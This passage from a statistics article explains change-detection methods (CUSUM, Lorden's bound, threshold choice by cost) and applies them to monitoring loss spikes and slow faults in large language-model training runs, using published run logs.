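The expected delay is the average detection delay. It depends partly on random variation in the readings before the change, because a CUSUM total that is already halfway to its limit will cross it sooner. Gary Lorden proposed using the worst case, in which the date of the change and the readings before it make the expected delay as long as possible. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change begins.

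### Lorden's limit

The log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence for a change. For one reading, it is the logarithm of the reading's probability density if the change has happened, divided by its density if it has not. Evidence from independent readings adds up. Let I be the average evidence per reading after the change, and let γ be the average run length the analyst requires. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule can have a worst-case expected delay much shorter than

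log γ / I

Rarer false alarms require more evidence, and evidence arrives at a limited rate, which limits how quickly any method can detect a change. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, sketch why a CUSUM comes close to this limit. Suppose the analyst starts a new test at every reading, and each test signals once the evidence gathered since it started exceeds log γ. If nothing changes, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever signalling, and Lorden showed that the first signal from any of them then takes at least γ readings on average. If a change occurs, the test that started at that moment needs about log γ / I readings. A CUSUM's total equals the largest amount of evidence that any of these tests has collected, so it signals when the first of them does. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure if the readings are independent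 and the analyst knows their distributions before and after the change.

For a lasting rise of one standard deviation, I is 0.5. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 is the ideal detector for this shift, and David Siegmund's approximation gives the following averages:

| Limit | Guaranteed run length | Approximate run length | Delay, shift of 1 s.d. | Delay, shift of 0.5 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
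| 4 | 55 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 148 | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 6 | 403 | 2,600 | 12 | 51 |

The guaranteed run length, e raised to the power of the limit, is safe but only about a sixth of the real run length, so an analyst who uses it to set the limit accepts a longer delay than necessary. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) recommends finding the limit by simulation instead.

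Making false alarms ten times rarer requires 2.3 more units of evidence. If the detector is tuned to the size of the shift, this delays detection by about five more readings for a shift of one standard deviation and about 18 for a shift half that size. Halme and Koivunen simulated the smaller shift and found that the delay grew with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, at the rate given by Lorden's formula.

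### The delay for a level shift and for a slope change

Suppose the noise is independent with standard deviation s and the analyst knows the old trend line exactly. After a level shift of size Δ, each reading lies Δ above the old line on average and contributes Δ²/(2s²) of evidence. The expected evidence reaches a threshold h after

n = 2hs²/Δ²

readings. Halving the size of the shift therefore makes the delay four times as long.

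After a slope change of d per period, the kth reading lies kd above the old line and contributes k²d²/(2s²). The sum of the squares from 1 to n is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, so the expected evidence after n periods is

d²n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(12s²)

For large n this is close to d²n³/(6s²), and it reaches h after roughly

n = (6hs²/d²)^(1/3)

periods. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derive the same cube root for networks of sensors, and their simulated delays agree well with the theory. The cube root makes the delay less sensitive to everything else. Halving the slope change lengthens the delay by about 59%, and doubling the threshold lengthens it by only 26%.

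In the same work, a detector built for level shifts caught slope changes almost as quickly as one built for slopes, but it dated them much less accurately. A simple CUSUM may therefore be enough for the alarm, as long as the analyst fits a bent line afterwards to estimate when the change began.

#### A doubling of the pace of AI progress

Suppose a capability index that was growing by 14 points a year starts growing by 28, with one observation a month. The extra growth d is 14/12, or 1.17 points a month. Let s be 2 points, which is close to the uncertainty implied by Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, and let h be 4.6, the logarithm of 100. This threshold guarantees an average run length of at least 100 months. The approximate formula gives

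(6 × 4.6 × 4/1.36)^(1/3) = 4.3 months

The exact sum is 2.4 after three months and 5.1 after four, so the expected evidence crosses the threshold in the fourth month. Noise can make the actual alarm come earlier or later. The evidence since the change has about a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold in month three, 56% in month four and 86% in month five.

An official who needs an answer within three months can fix the delay first and then look for the rule with the fewest false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. In this example, lowering the threshold to 2.4 would bring the expected crossing forward by a month but cut the guaranteed run length from 100 months to 11.

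Assuming one observation a month is also optimistic for the ECI frontier. If new records arrive every 53 days, the expected evidence crosses 4.6 at the third record, more than five months after the change.

The formula gives a much better result for a dense series such as a training log. Suppose the loss has noise of 0.01 per step and begins to drift above its old trend by 0.01 per thousand steps. With a guaranteed run length of 100,000 steps, the expected delay is about 410 steps. By then the loss is only 0.004 above its old trend, less than half the noise in a single step. This calculation assumes independent noise and a known trend.

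#### When the old slope is uncertain

In practice the analyst has to estimate the old line from a limited number of readings. Error in the estimated slope can then account for some of the new growth, which weakens the evidence for a change. In the next table, which repeats the capability example, the analyst fits the old line from the data and compares a straight line with one that bends at the true date.

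| Monthly readings before the change | Months until expected evidence reaches 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20 |
| 12 | 7 |
| 24 | 5 |
| Old line known exactly | 4 |

The standard error of the old slope is 5.7 points a year with six earlier readings and 2 with twelve, so with only six it is hard to establish a doubling from 14 points a year. These delays still assume that the analyst knows when to look for the bend. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) describes a more realistic procedure, for a different kind of change, that compares the data before and after every possible date. Searching over dates creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher.

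#### When the model lets the slope drift

If the model lets the slope drift, masking makes each new reading provide less evidence of the change. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend Lorden's result to evidence that arrives at a changing rate. The delay is then roughly the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach log γ. The delay is shorter when the evidence per reading keeps growing, as it does after a slope change with a fixed reference line. Detection becomes extremely slow if the evidence per reading fades as fast as 1/n, because the total then grows only as the logarithm of time.

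In the worked example, masking eventually stops the evidence from growing. When the slope doubles from 1 to 2, the expected log-likelihood ratio never exceeds about 3.6, which is below a threshold of 4.6. If the slope drifts as the model assumes, a change of that size is not very unusual, so a better alarm rule cannot solve the problem. The stiff reference model avoids it when the slope is normally steady.

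### What chance produces in a million steps

A normal error exceeds three standard deviations on the high side with probability 0.00135, and five with probability 0.00000029. Over 1.1 million training steps, chance alone should therefore produce about 1,500 errors above three standard deviations and 0.3 above five. A limit of five looks very safe only if the errors are normal and independent and the engineers watch a single series.

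#### Heavy tails

Noise has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t with ten degrees of freedom is a mild case that looks almost normal on a chart. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives these counts over 1.1 million steps:

| Limit | Normal noise | Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1,500 | 4,000 |
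| 5 standard deviations | 0.3 | 130 |
| 10 standard deviations | 0 | 0.3 |

The limit has to double from five to ten to give the protection listed in the normal table. In the four *K2-Horizon* runs of this length, a limit of five on a median-based scale flagged between 30 and 403 spike episodes. On that scale, t-distributed noise would produce about 220 crossings without any fault, so the count alone doesn't show how many episodes had a real cause.

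*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured gradient noise during a language model's training and found heavy tails. This is only indirect evidence about the loss, and averaging the loss over 20 million tokens should make its tails lighter. Engineers can check their own log by counting how often values exceed three, four and five standard deviations during healthy stretches.

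Requiring two successive errors above five standard deviations before raising an alarm reduces false alarms and delays detection by only one step. With the t noise, such a pair would occur by chance about 0.015 times in the whole run. This calculation assumes the errors are independent.

#### Correlated errors

Even weak correlation between neighbouring errors causes many more false alarms. With a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically at longer lags, the average run length of the CUSUM with a limit of 5 falls from about 940 readings to roughly 200. Romano, Rigaill and Runge (2020) warn in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* that standard detectors can greatly overestimate the number of changes in such data. Their method fits a drifting level, correlated noise and abrupt jumps together, much as a DLM with an autoregressive component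 does.

Modelling the correlation corrects the false alarm rate, but shifts still take longer to detect than in independent noise, because correlated readings contain less information about a level shift. At a correlation of 0.6, a small shift takes about four times as long to detect. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) gives an example from industrial quality control. With the average run length before a false alarm fixed at 200 samples, the delay in detecting a 1% change rose in one setting from 1.5 to 4.6 samples when the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

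Slope changes are less affected, because the gap from the old trend keeps growing and eventually stands out from slowly varying noise. In the capability example where the old trend line is known, a noise correlation of 0.6 lengthens the detection delay from four months to five if the monitor models the correlation correctly.

#### Many metrics at once

A team may monitor the loss, the gradient norm and dozens of benchmark scores. If 20 independent metrics each have an average run length of 1,000 checks, the first false alarm from any of them comes after about 50 checks. To bring the combined run length back to 1,000, each metric needs a run length of 20,000, which adds log 20, or 3.0, to its threshold. For a shift of one standard deviation, the higher threshold delays detection by about six readings.

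Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if nothing ever changes, a monitor with a finite average run length will still eventually signal, and every alarm will be false. A longer run length doesn't make the first alarm any more trustworthy in that case. They propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time, a ratio they call "error over patience".

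For example, a team might accept an average of 0.1 false reports over 1,000 checks, or one per 10,000. Dividing this allowance evenly among 20 metrics gives each a required run length of 200,000 checks and a CUSUM threshold of about 12.2, compared with 9.2 for a single metric. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a less strict method that lowers the threshold when several metrics show evidence together. It does not require independent metrics, which is useful because loss and gradient norm often move together.

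Extra metrics can also speed up detection when one change affects many of them. In the model of Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, the evidence from independent series adds up, so eight equally affected metrics would halve the delay in detecting a slope change. Benchmarks that test similar skills would give a smaller gain because they share much of their noise.

### Calibrating a monitor

Real data break the textbook assumptions, so the analyst should measure the monitor's performance before relying on it, starting with simulation. The analyst uses the fitted model to generate thousands of series with no change in trend, and runs the whole monitor on each, including any steps that estimate variances or restart the filter. They then adjust the threshold until the average run length before a false alarm matches the target. Halme and Koivunen used 5,000 simulations to set an average run length of 1,000.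 The standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 5,000 simulations give a standard error of about 1.4% of the mean. Repeating the simulations with heavier tails and correlated noise shows how much the threshold depends on the assumptions about noise.

Next, the analyst replays past runs one reading at a time, with variances set from earlier data only, and counts the alarms in stretches the engineers consider healthy. Even if the monitor gives no false alarm in N independent readings, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3/N, so showing that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 steps takes about 300,000 healthy steps without one. Replaying 18 frontier records without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below one in six records.

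The replay should include training branches that the engineers later abandoned. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, 69% of the spike episodes were on such branches, so a test on the final log alone would have excluded them.

The analyst also needs a definition of failure that does not depend on the alarm. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. In one set of four runs that differed only in random seed, two diverged, so the study repeats each experiment with 20 seeds. Testing a monitor on a single run of a risky configuration could easily make it look better or worse than it is.

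Past runs seldom contain enough failures of each kind to measure the delay, so the analyst should add artificial changes of known size to healthy logs at many dates. These should include single stray values, lasting jumps and slow rises, because a monitor tested only on sudden spikes might miss a slow rise. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 404 million parameters. Their losses were almost the same for most of training, until the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily and did not recover.

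Finally, the analyst reports the delay and the false alarm rate together for several thresholds, using runs that were not used to choose those thresholds. The average delay should be reported with the spread of delays and the share of changes missed. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) compares warning rules for loss spikes in a transformer. Several rules caught all 23 spikes, including one based on the minimum loss. A rule that catches all 23 could still have a true detection rate as low as 88%, so this result cannot show which of those rules is best.

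### Choosing the threshold by cost

A threshold should reflect what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a needless intervention, D the cost of each period that a real change goes unnoticed, and p the chance that a real change begins in any period. With an average run length of γ, the expected cost per period is approximately

F/γ + pD × (expected delay)

Since the delay grows by about log γ / I, the cost is lowest when

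γ = F × I/(pD)

Suppose engineers average the loss over blocks of 100 steps and want to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, so I = 0.5. A real fault begins once every 2,000 blocks on average. Each block trained after the fault is wasted, and a needless intervention wastes the equivalent of 20 blocks. The best run length is then 20 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 20,000 blocks, which corresponds to a CUSUM limit of about 8. The table shows the waste over 2,000 blocks, measured in blocks.

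| Limit | Run length | False alarms | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 940 | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 0.3 | 20 | 21 |

The usual limit of 5 would lead to almost three times the loss of the best limit, mostly because of false alarms. Setting the limit too high does much less harm here, since each extra unit adds only two blocks of delay. This can reverse if false alarms do little harm. If the monitor only sends an engineer a message that takes the equivalent of one block to check, the best run length falls to 1,000 blocks and the best limit to about 5. A low limit therefore makes sense for a notification, and a higher one for an automatic rollback.

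Damage from delay can compound, so it is not always realistic to assume the same damage in every period. For damage that grows by a fixed factor β per period, Halme and Koivunen describe a solution by H. Vincent Poor that adds log β to the CUSUM total at every reading. With β = 1.1, the allowance in the example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.4. If there is a fixed deadline instead, such as the deletion of the last sound checkpoint, the engineers should set the required delay first, as Mei does, and then accept the resulting false alarm rate.

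A probability of change is more useful than long-run averages to an official who may face only one such decision. If missing an acceleration would be four times as harmful as a needless inquiry, and the decision cannot wait, the official should open an inquiry once the probability of an acceleration exceeds 20%. If the official can wait for another reading, the threshold should usually be higher, because that reading may resolve the uncertainty after only a short delay.

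## Monitoring the loss of a live training run

A fault in a training run can raise the loss within a few steps or over tens of thousands. A monitor has to detect both kinds of rise, and it needs an estimate of how the loss would behave without a fault.

### Subtracting the expected curve

The loss of a healthy run falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A filter with a nearly fixed slope would register this slowing as a slope change, so the analyst should first subtract a curve that describes the normal decline.

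Smaller models can supply that curve. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, divided the loss curves of language models of different sizes by their final values and plotted them against the fraction of training completed. The curves almost coincided, a pattern known as collapse. For this to happen, the models must share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a value of

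τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters) and D is the total number of training tokens. The value of τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

On a log scale, dividing by the final loss means subtracting a constant. If Lₜ is the loss and ℓₜ the normalized reference curve, the monitor should therefore track

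yₜ = log Lₜ − log ℓₜ

While the run follows the reference, yₜ fluctuates around a constant, the log of the run's final loss. The DLM's level estimates this constant, and a nonzero slope means the run is leaving the reference curve. Bergsma and colleagues choose the constant that best aligns the run with their smallest model between 25% and 50% of training. Keeping it fixed after that prevents a slow fault from shifting the baseline.

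If no smaller run has matching settings, a formula can take its place. With t as the fraction of training completed and η(t) as the learning-rate schedule, the curve is proportional to

((1 + 0.001)/(t + 0.001))ᵐ + b(η(t) + 0.1)^q

The exponent m is fixed at 0.05, while b depends on τ, and q depends on the number of tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues fitted b and q to models with 111 million parameters. The resulting curves closely matched the training curve of a model with 3.3 billion parameters, which took 1,000 times as much computation to train.

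If the curve were not subtracted, the filter would have to track a fivefold change in slope even in a healthy run. In a run of 1.1 million steps, the formula's first term alone falls by 0.045% per thousand steps a tenth of the way through, but by only 0.009% at the halfway point.

Collapse seems to hold widely. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that normalized curves from models of different sizes varied mainly because of their random seeds. *Abra* (2026) finds the same pattern in six image-generating models after the first 15% of training, and proposes using it to diagnose runs in progress. At production scale, four *K2-Horizon* models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens followed nearly the same normalized curve, although their sizes differed almost tenfold. The curves of the older Llama-2 models, whose τ varied,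 do not collapse, so a laboratory that wants a reference curve has to plan for it when choosing its settings.

Further evidence favours using related runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods forecast the rest of real training runs from the first 20%. One language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 39% less error on loss curves when it was given the complete curves of three similar runs.

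#### A slow fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run

The best published case for monitoring against a reference comes from one of Bergsma and colleagues' runs. The smoothed training loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing its curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started near 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only at certain sub-batch sizes. The team fixed the error and restarted from before the divergence, and the run then followed the reference closely.

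The gap between 60% and 90% was about 126 billion training tokens. But the team appears to have dated the fault in hindsight, so the case shows that the log contained the evidence, not when a live alarm would have sounded. Healthy runs can also depart from the reference. In the larger models of the same series, the training loss fell further than expected late in training, while the loss on held-out text remained as expected. A monitor for faults should therefore treat upward and downward departures differently.

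### Known changes of learning rate and data

Engineers decide the learning rate in advance, so the monitor can use it as an input. Lowering the learning rate usually makes the loss fall faster for a while. Without this input, the monitor could wrongly flag that as a slope change, or miss a real fault that cancels part of the expected improvement.

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) fitted a formula to the loss under a schedule that cuts the learning rate at 80% and 90% of training. The formula accurately predicted the loss under two other schedules, for models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters.

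The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a natural measure of training progress, but it doesn't fully determine the loss. In an experiment in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), eleven runs started from the same checkpoint, used the same data order and stopped at the same sum, but those whose learning rate decayed faster ended with a lower loss. The ratio of batch size to learning rate therefore matters too, and engineers know both the sum and the ratio beforehand. The experiment used plain gradient descent, so the exact relationship it found may not hold for the more complex optimizers that large runs use.

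The analyst can treat a change of data like any other known intervention and widen the variance of the level for that one step.

The second phase of the *K2-Horizon* flagship, a model with 375 billion parameters, shows when this adjustment is not enough. When the team introduced the new data, it also restarted the learning rate near zero and raised it to its old peak over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10, and about half of that jump had disappeared by the end of the phase. Part of the jump reflected the new data and part was temporary, and ordinary learning reduced the loss further. After such a change, the analyst should suspend all but the most extreme alarms until the learning rate has recovered, then estimate the slope again.

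### One fast filter and one slow filter

The fast filter runs at every step to detect spikes. Suppose the noise in the log loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the loss, and the filter moves its estimate of the level by 5% of each forecast error. A single reading 18% above the forecast would raise the level by 0.9%, almost one standard deviation. If the update caps errors at three standard deviations, the level rises by only 0.15%.

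The cap applies only to the update, and the alarm still uses the full error. After a lasting jump of the same size, the capped filter takes about 60 steps to adjust halfway, compared with 14 for the ordinary filter. This slower adjustment helps here because the errors stay large and visible for longer.

The slow filter uses averages over blocks of, say, 500 steps, excluding steps that the fast filter flagged. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging reduces it to 0.045%. An evidence threshold of 9.2 guarantees at least 10,000 blocks between false alarms on average. If the loss begins to rise by 0.1% per thousand steps relative to its reference, the expected evidence crosses this threshold in the fourth block, or after 2,000 steps.

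This precision makes the slow filter especially sensitive to errors in the reference slope. An error of just 0.01% per thousand steps would make a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 7 give a false alarm after about 8,000 steps. Re-estimating the slope from 50,000 healthy steps reduces its standard error to about 0.0003% per thousand steps, which removes most of the problem.

Part of the noise comes from the batches, since some texts are harder to predict than others. Two pairs of *K2-Horizon* models received identical batches at every step. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's would cancel the noise they share but add the noise specific to the second model. If the noise in the two losses has equal variance, the difference is less noisy than a single loss only when the correlation between their noise exceeds 0.5. Someone could use the released logs to check whether it does.

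### How the K2-Horizon team monitored its runs

The team used a much simpler monitor on its flagship. Every half hour, it applied two tests to the losses from the last 35 minutes. If ten consecutive steps all had losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, the monitor restarted the run from the last regular checkpoint before the high losses began. The looser test sent a message if it found five steps above 0.95, with one above 0.99.

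Requiring ten high losses in a row prevents restarts for brief disturbances. Half of the spikes in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. But fixed limits suit only one range of losses, and *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers must reset them when the range shifts. In the second phase the loss still averaged 0.98 at the end, so with these limits the looser test would have sent messages for most of the phase. Limits on forecast errors would not have needed resetting once the filter had settled at the new level.

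#### Counting spikes with a rolling median

To compare its runs, the team calculated a score for every step:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ)/(1.4826 × MADₜ)

In this formula, yₜ is the raw loss and mₜ is its median over a trailing window of 1% of the run. MADₜ is the median distance of the losses in the window from their rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation if the noise is normal. Short spikes barely affect either median, but they would distort a mean and an ordinary standard deviation. A spike episode starts when the score exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

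The team applied this score to the path that led to each final model and to the branches they had abandoned after a rollback, which here means a return to a checkpoint more than 250 steps earlier.

| Run | Steps | Spikes, final path | Spikes, abandoned branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
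| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The number of spikes is a poor guide to how much intervention a run needs. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes on its final path and one rollback, while the 32B model had 13 rollbacks with fewer than half as many spikes. Restarting automatically whenever the score exceeded 5 would have interrupted the 3.7B run more than 200 times for spikes from which it recovered.

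Size alone doesn't explain the differences either. The flagship was the least stable, with 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase, but the 7B model was the second least stable of the six. Its deepest rollback undid 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run. A rollback that deep suggests that the trouble began long before anyone acted, although there could be other reasons.

The score uses only a trailing window, so it could run live. But the published counts involve some hindsight, because the team scored the abandoned branches against the median and noise of the final path. A live monitor on a troubled branch would have had only that branch's own recent losses for comparison.

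#### A wide excursion, and spikes that came back

The widest spike the team illustrates began at step 84,114 of the first phase and took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss was still above its baseline when the branch ended 433 steps later. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without trouble. The rollback discarded 2,546 steps, or about 85 billion tokens.

Almost any rule would detect a spike that large within a few steps. An instant alarm could have saved at most the last 433 steps, 17% of the steps lost. The rest were lost because of the choice of checkpoint.

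Another incident shows that a quick restart can fail. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of the ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

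The loss at the step 199,500 checkpoint looked normal, but training from it nearly always failed. Even a perfect spike alarm would send the run back to that checkpoint. The monitor should therefore count repeated alarms near the same step and, after two or three, call an engineer or choose an older checkpoint. The *K2-Horizon* team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts and treated them as a signal for an engineer to decide how far to go back.

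#### Comparison with K2-V2

The live monitor's design came from the team's previous model. *K2-V2* (2025) documents that model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained for 1.25 million steps. That model's monitor also required the lowest loss in a window to exceed one limit and the highest to exceed another, but it ran these tests at every step. When a severe spike occurred around step 464,000, the monitor detected it immediately and restarted the job. The team let narrow spikes pass but rolled the run back after wide ones, because it had found that wide spikes sometimes reduced the model's performance on later tasks.

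In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training, compared with only 43% to 67% in the *K2-Horizon* runs that kept a constant peak learning rate. The 0.9B model was the only *K2-Horizon* model whose learning rate declined over the run, as it had in *K2-V2*, and 91% of its spikes came early. The team suspects that a constant high learning rate causes spikes to continue, but the comparison can't prove it because several other settings also differed. Even so, a monitor for such a run should not relax its limits as training goes on.

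### Why spikes happen and how to prevent them

Bad data can't fully explain loss spikes. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google engineers handled dozens of spikes in an earlier large model. They restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When they later fed the skipped batches to the model, it trained normally. A spike therefore seems to require both a particular batch and a particular model state, which would also explain why a deeper rollback helped the *K2-Horizon* flagship.

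Molybog and colleagues attribute training instability to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. They argue that when successive gradients become correlated, the updates can grow large and point in directions almost unrelated to lowering the loss. In their experiments, the 546-billion-parameter model had prominent spikes and the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate instability, while models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed no explosive divergence. Warning rules developed on small models may therefore fail on large ones.

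*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces a related mechanism in a 10-million-parameter transformer (the standard type of language model). Before each of seven spikes, the running average of squared gradients shrank at a steady rate, so Adam was dividing by an ever smaller number. Lowering β₂, the setting that controls how slowly old values fade from this average, reduced the number of spikes in this model and in one with 187 million parameters. According to the paper, random differences between batches make it hard to predict the exact step of a spike.

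The running average of squared gradients can halve in about 700 steps when β₂ is 0.999, which might leave time for a warning. It can halve in 14 steps when β₂ is 0.95, the value in *K2-Horizon*'s later training stages. If the team also used 0.95 in the main runs, any warning from this mechanism would have been very short.

Other preventive measures include limiting the size of the gradient and carefully tuning τ. This tuning reduced spikes in the small-scale tests for *K2-V2*. Many training recipes also add the z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large. But Chen and colleagues describe "time-bomb" spikes that build up slowly and appear only after long training, even in model designs that largely suppress fast spikes. As prevention improves, slow faults could make up a larger share of the remaining faults, which would make alarms for fast spikes less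 important.

### Can a monitor warn of a spike in advance?

In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm gave a clear signal of a coming loss spike only in the last ten steps before it. *K2-Horizon* modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for the time since the last restart and for recent spikes. For each standard deviation increase in the log gradient norm during those ten steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The paper cautions that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

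Even this signal would produce mostly false alarms. The flagship's first phase had 267 spikes, counting the abandoned branches, over at least 210,000 steps, so the average chance of a spike at any step was at most 0.13%. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise that chance to about 0.5%. Ten steps of warning is also too short for a person to respond, though software could save the model's state.

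#### A test on small transformers

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* reports much better results in a simpler setting. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, with 8,000 updates per run. They chose warning rules on 16 runs and tested them on 16 others, which contained 23 spikes. A warning counted as a success if it came in the 500 updates before a spike.

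Their main rule estimates the dimension of the loss series, roughly the number of independent quantities that describe its recent movement. It warned of 22 of the 23 spikes, while a rule based on roughness warned of all 23. Roughness is the standard deviation of the changes between successive log losses, divided by the standard deviation of the log losses. Both rules gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates.

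The square of roughness is approximately 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Low roughness, which was the warning sign here, therefore means that successive losses have become strongly correlated. A DLM user would check the correlation of successive forecast errors anyway, and could monitor it in the same way with almost no extra computation.

Over 1.1 million steps, this false alarm rate amounts to about 268 false alarms, or one every 4,100 steps. Four of the five *K2-Horizon* models trained in a single phase had fewer spikes than that on their final paths. If each false alarm sent the run back 250 steps, the run would lose 67,000 steps, or 6% of its length. The rule would be more useful for deciding when to save an extra checkpoint or record more detailed measurements.

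The result may not apply to language models. The spikes in this test were "slingshots", abrupt rises from which training recovers. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have observed slingshots mainly in small tasks like this one, and that a study of GPT training found none.

#### A test on real runs that failed

Zhao and colleagues tested whether 100 real runs that later failed could be distinguished from 200 similar healthy ones. When the log ended 2% of the training budget before the failure, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the log ended 10% of the budget before the failure, the three language models tested did so only 61% to 67% of the time.

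A standard machine-learning method applied to statistics of the curve caught 41% of the failures when it ran live with one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs. Language models with access to the code and settings did no better. Only one rule caught more, but it measured the same quantity that had been used to define 38 of the failures.

LC-PFN, a statistical curve fitter, forecast loss curves almost as well as the best language models, but as a failure monitor it did no better than chance. This is discouraging for any monitor that relies on forecasts. However, the test included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, where logs are often noisier, so it doesn't settle how well a DLM with a good reference curve would do on a large pre-training run.

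### Checking every update before accepting it

If warnings are unreliable, a controller can instead limit the damage from bad updates. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) tests one that checks each update before the run accepts it. The controller measures the updated model's loss on a fixed set of 16 examples and subtracts a running average of earlier accepted measurements. If the difference exceeds a limit, the controller restores the last accepted state, including that of the optimizer.

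This difference is a forecast error, which the paper calls an "innovation". The running average is equivalent to the settled filter of a local level model. However, the paper makes clear that the controller assumes no state-space model. The controller has no forecast variance, and its limit is a fixed amount of loss.

In the experiments, Or trained an image classifier and a small character-level transformer for only 250 steps each, with 20 random seeds. At step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. The loss peaked lower and recovered sooner with the controller than without it. Or made the fault deliberately extreme and presents the test as a diagnostic exercise, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller would handle faults that occur naturally in large runs.

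The paper also proves that no accepted update can raise the measured loss above the running average by more than the limit. A slow divergence can still satisfy this guarantee, because the average rises along with the loss. If the average gives each new measurement a 10% weight and the limit is 0.1, the loss could rise by almost 0.01 at every step indefinitely without a rejection. The controller would also have had trouble with the flagship's recurring spikes, which required restarting the run from a sound state thousands of steps earlier.

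Measuring the loss on 16 examples takes little compute compared with training on a batch of more than 2,000 text sequences. Keeping a copy of the last accepted state is harder at scale. For the *K2-Horizon* flagship, the parameters and Adam's two running averages would take up about 4.5 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

The fixed set of examples may be the most useful part of the design because it removes the noise caused by differences between batches. A DLM could track the loss on a larger fixed set, measured every few hundred steps, and detect slow changes that are hidden in the training loss. The examples must stay out of the training data, or the model could memorise them.

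### What a DLM would add to the median score

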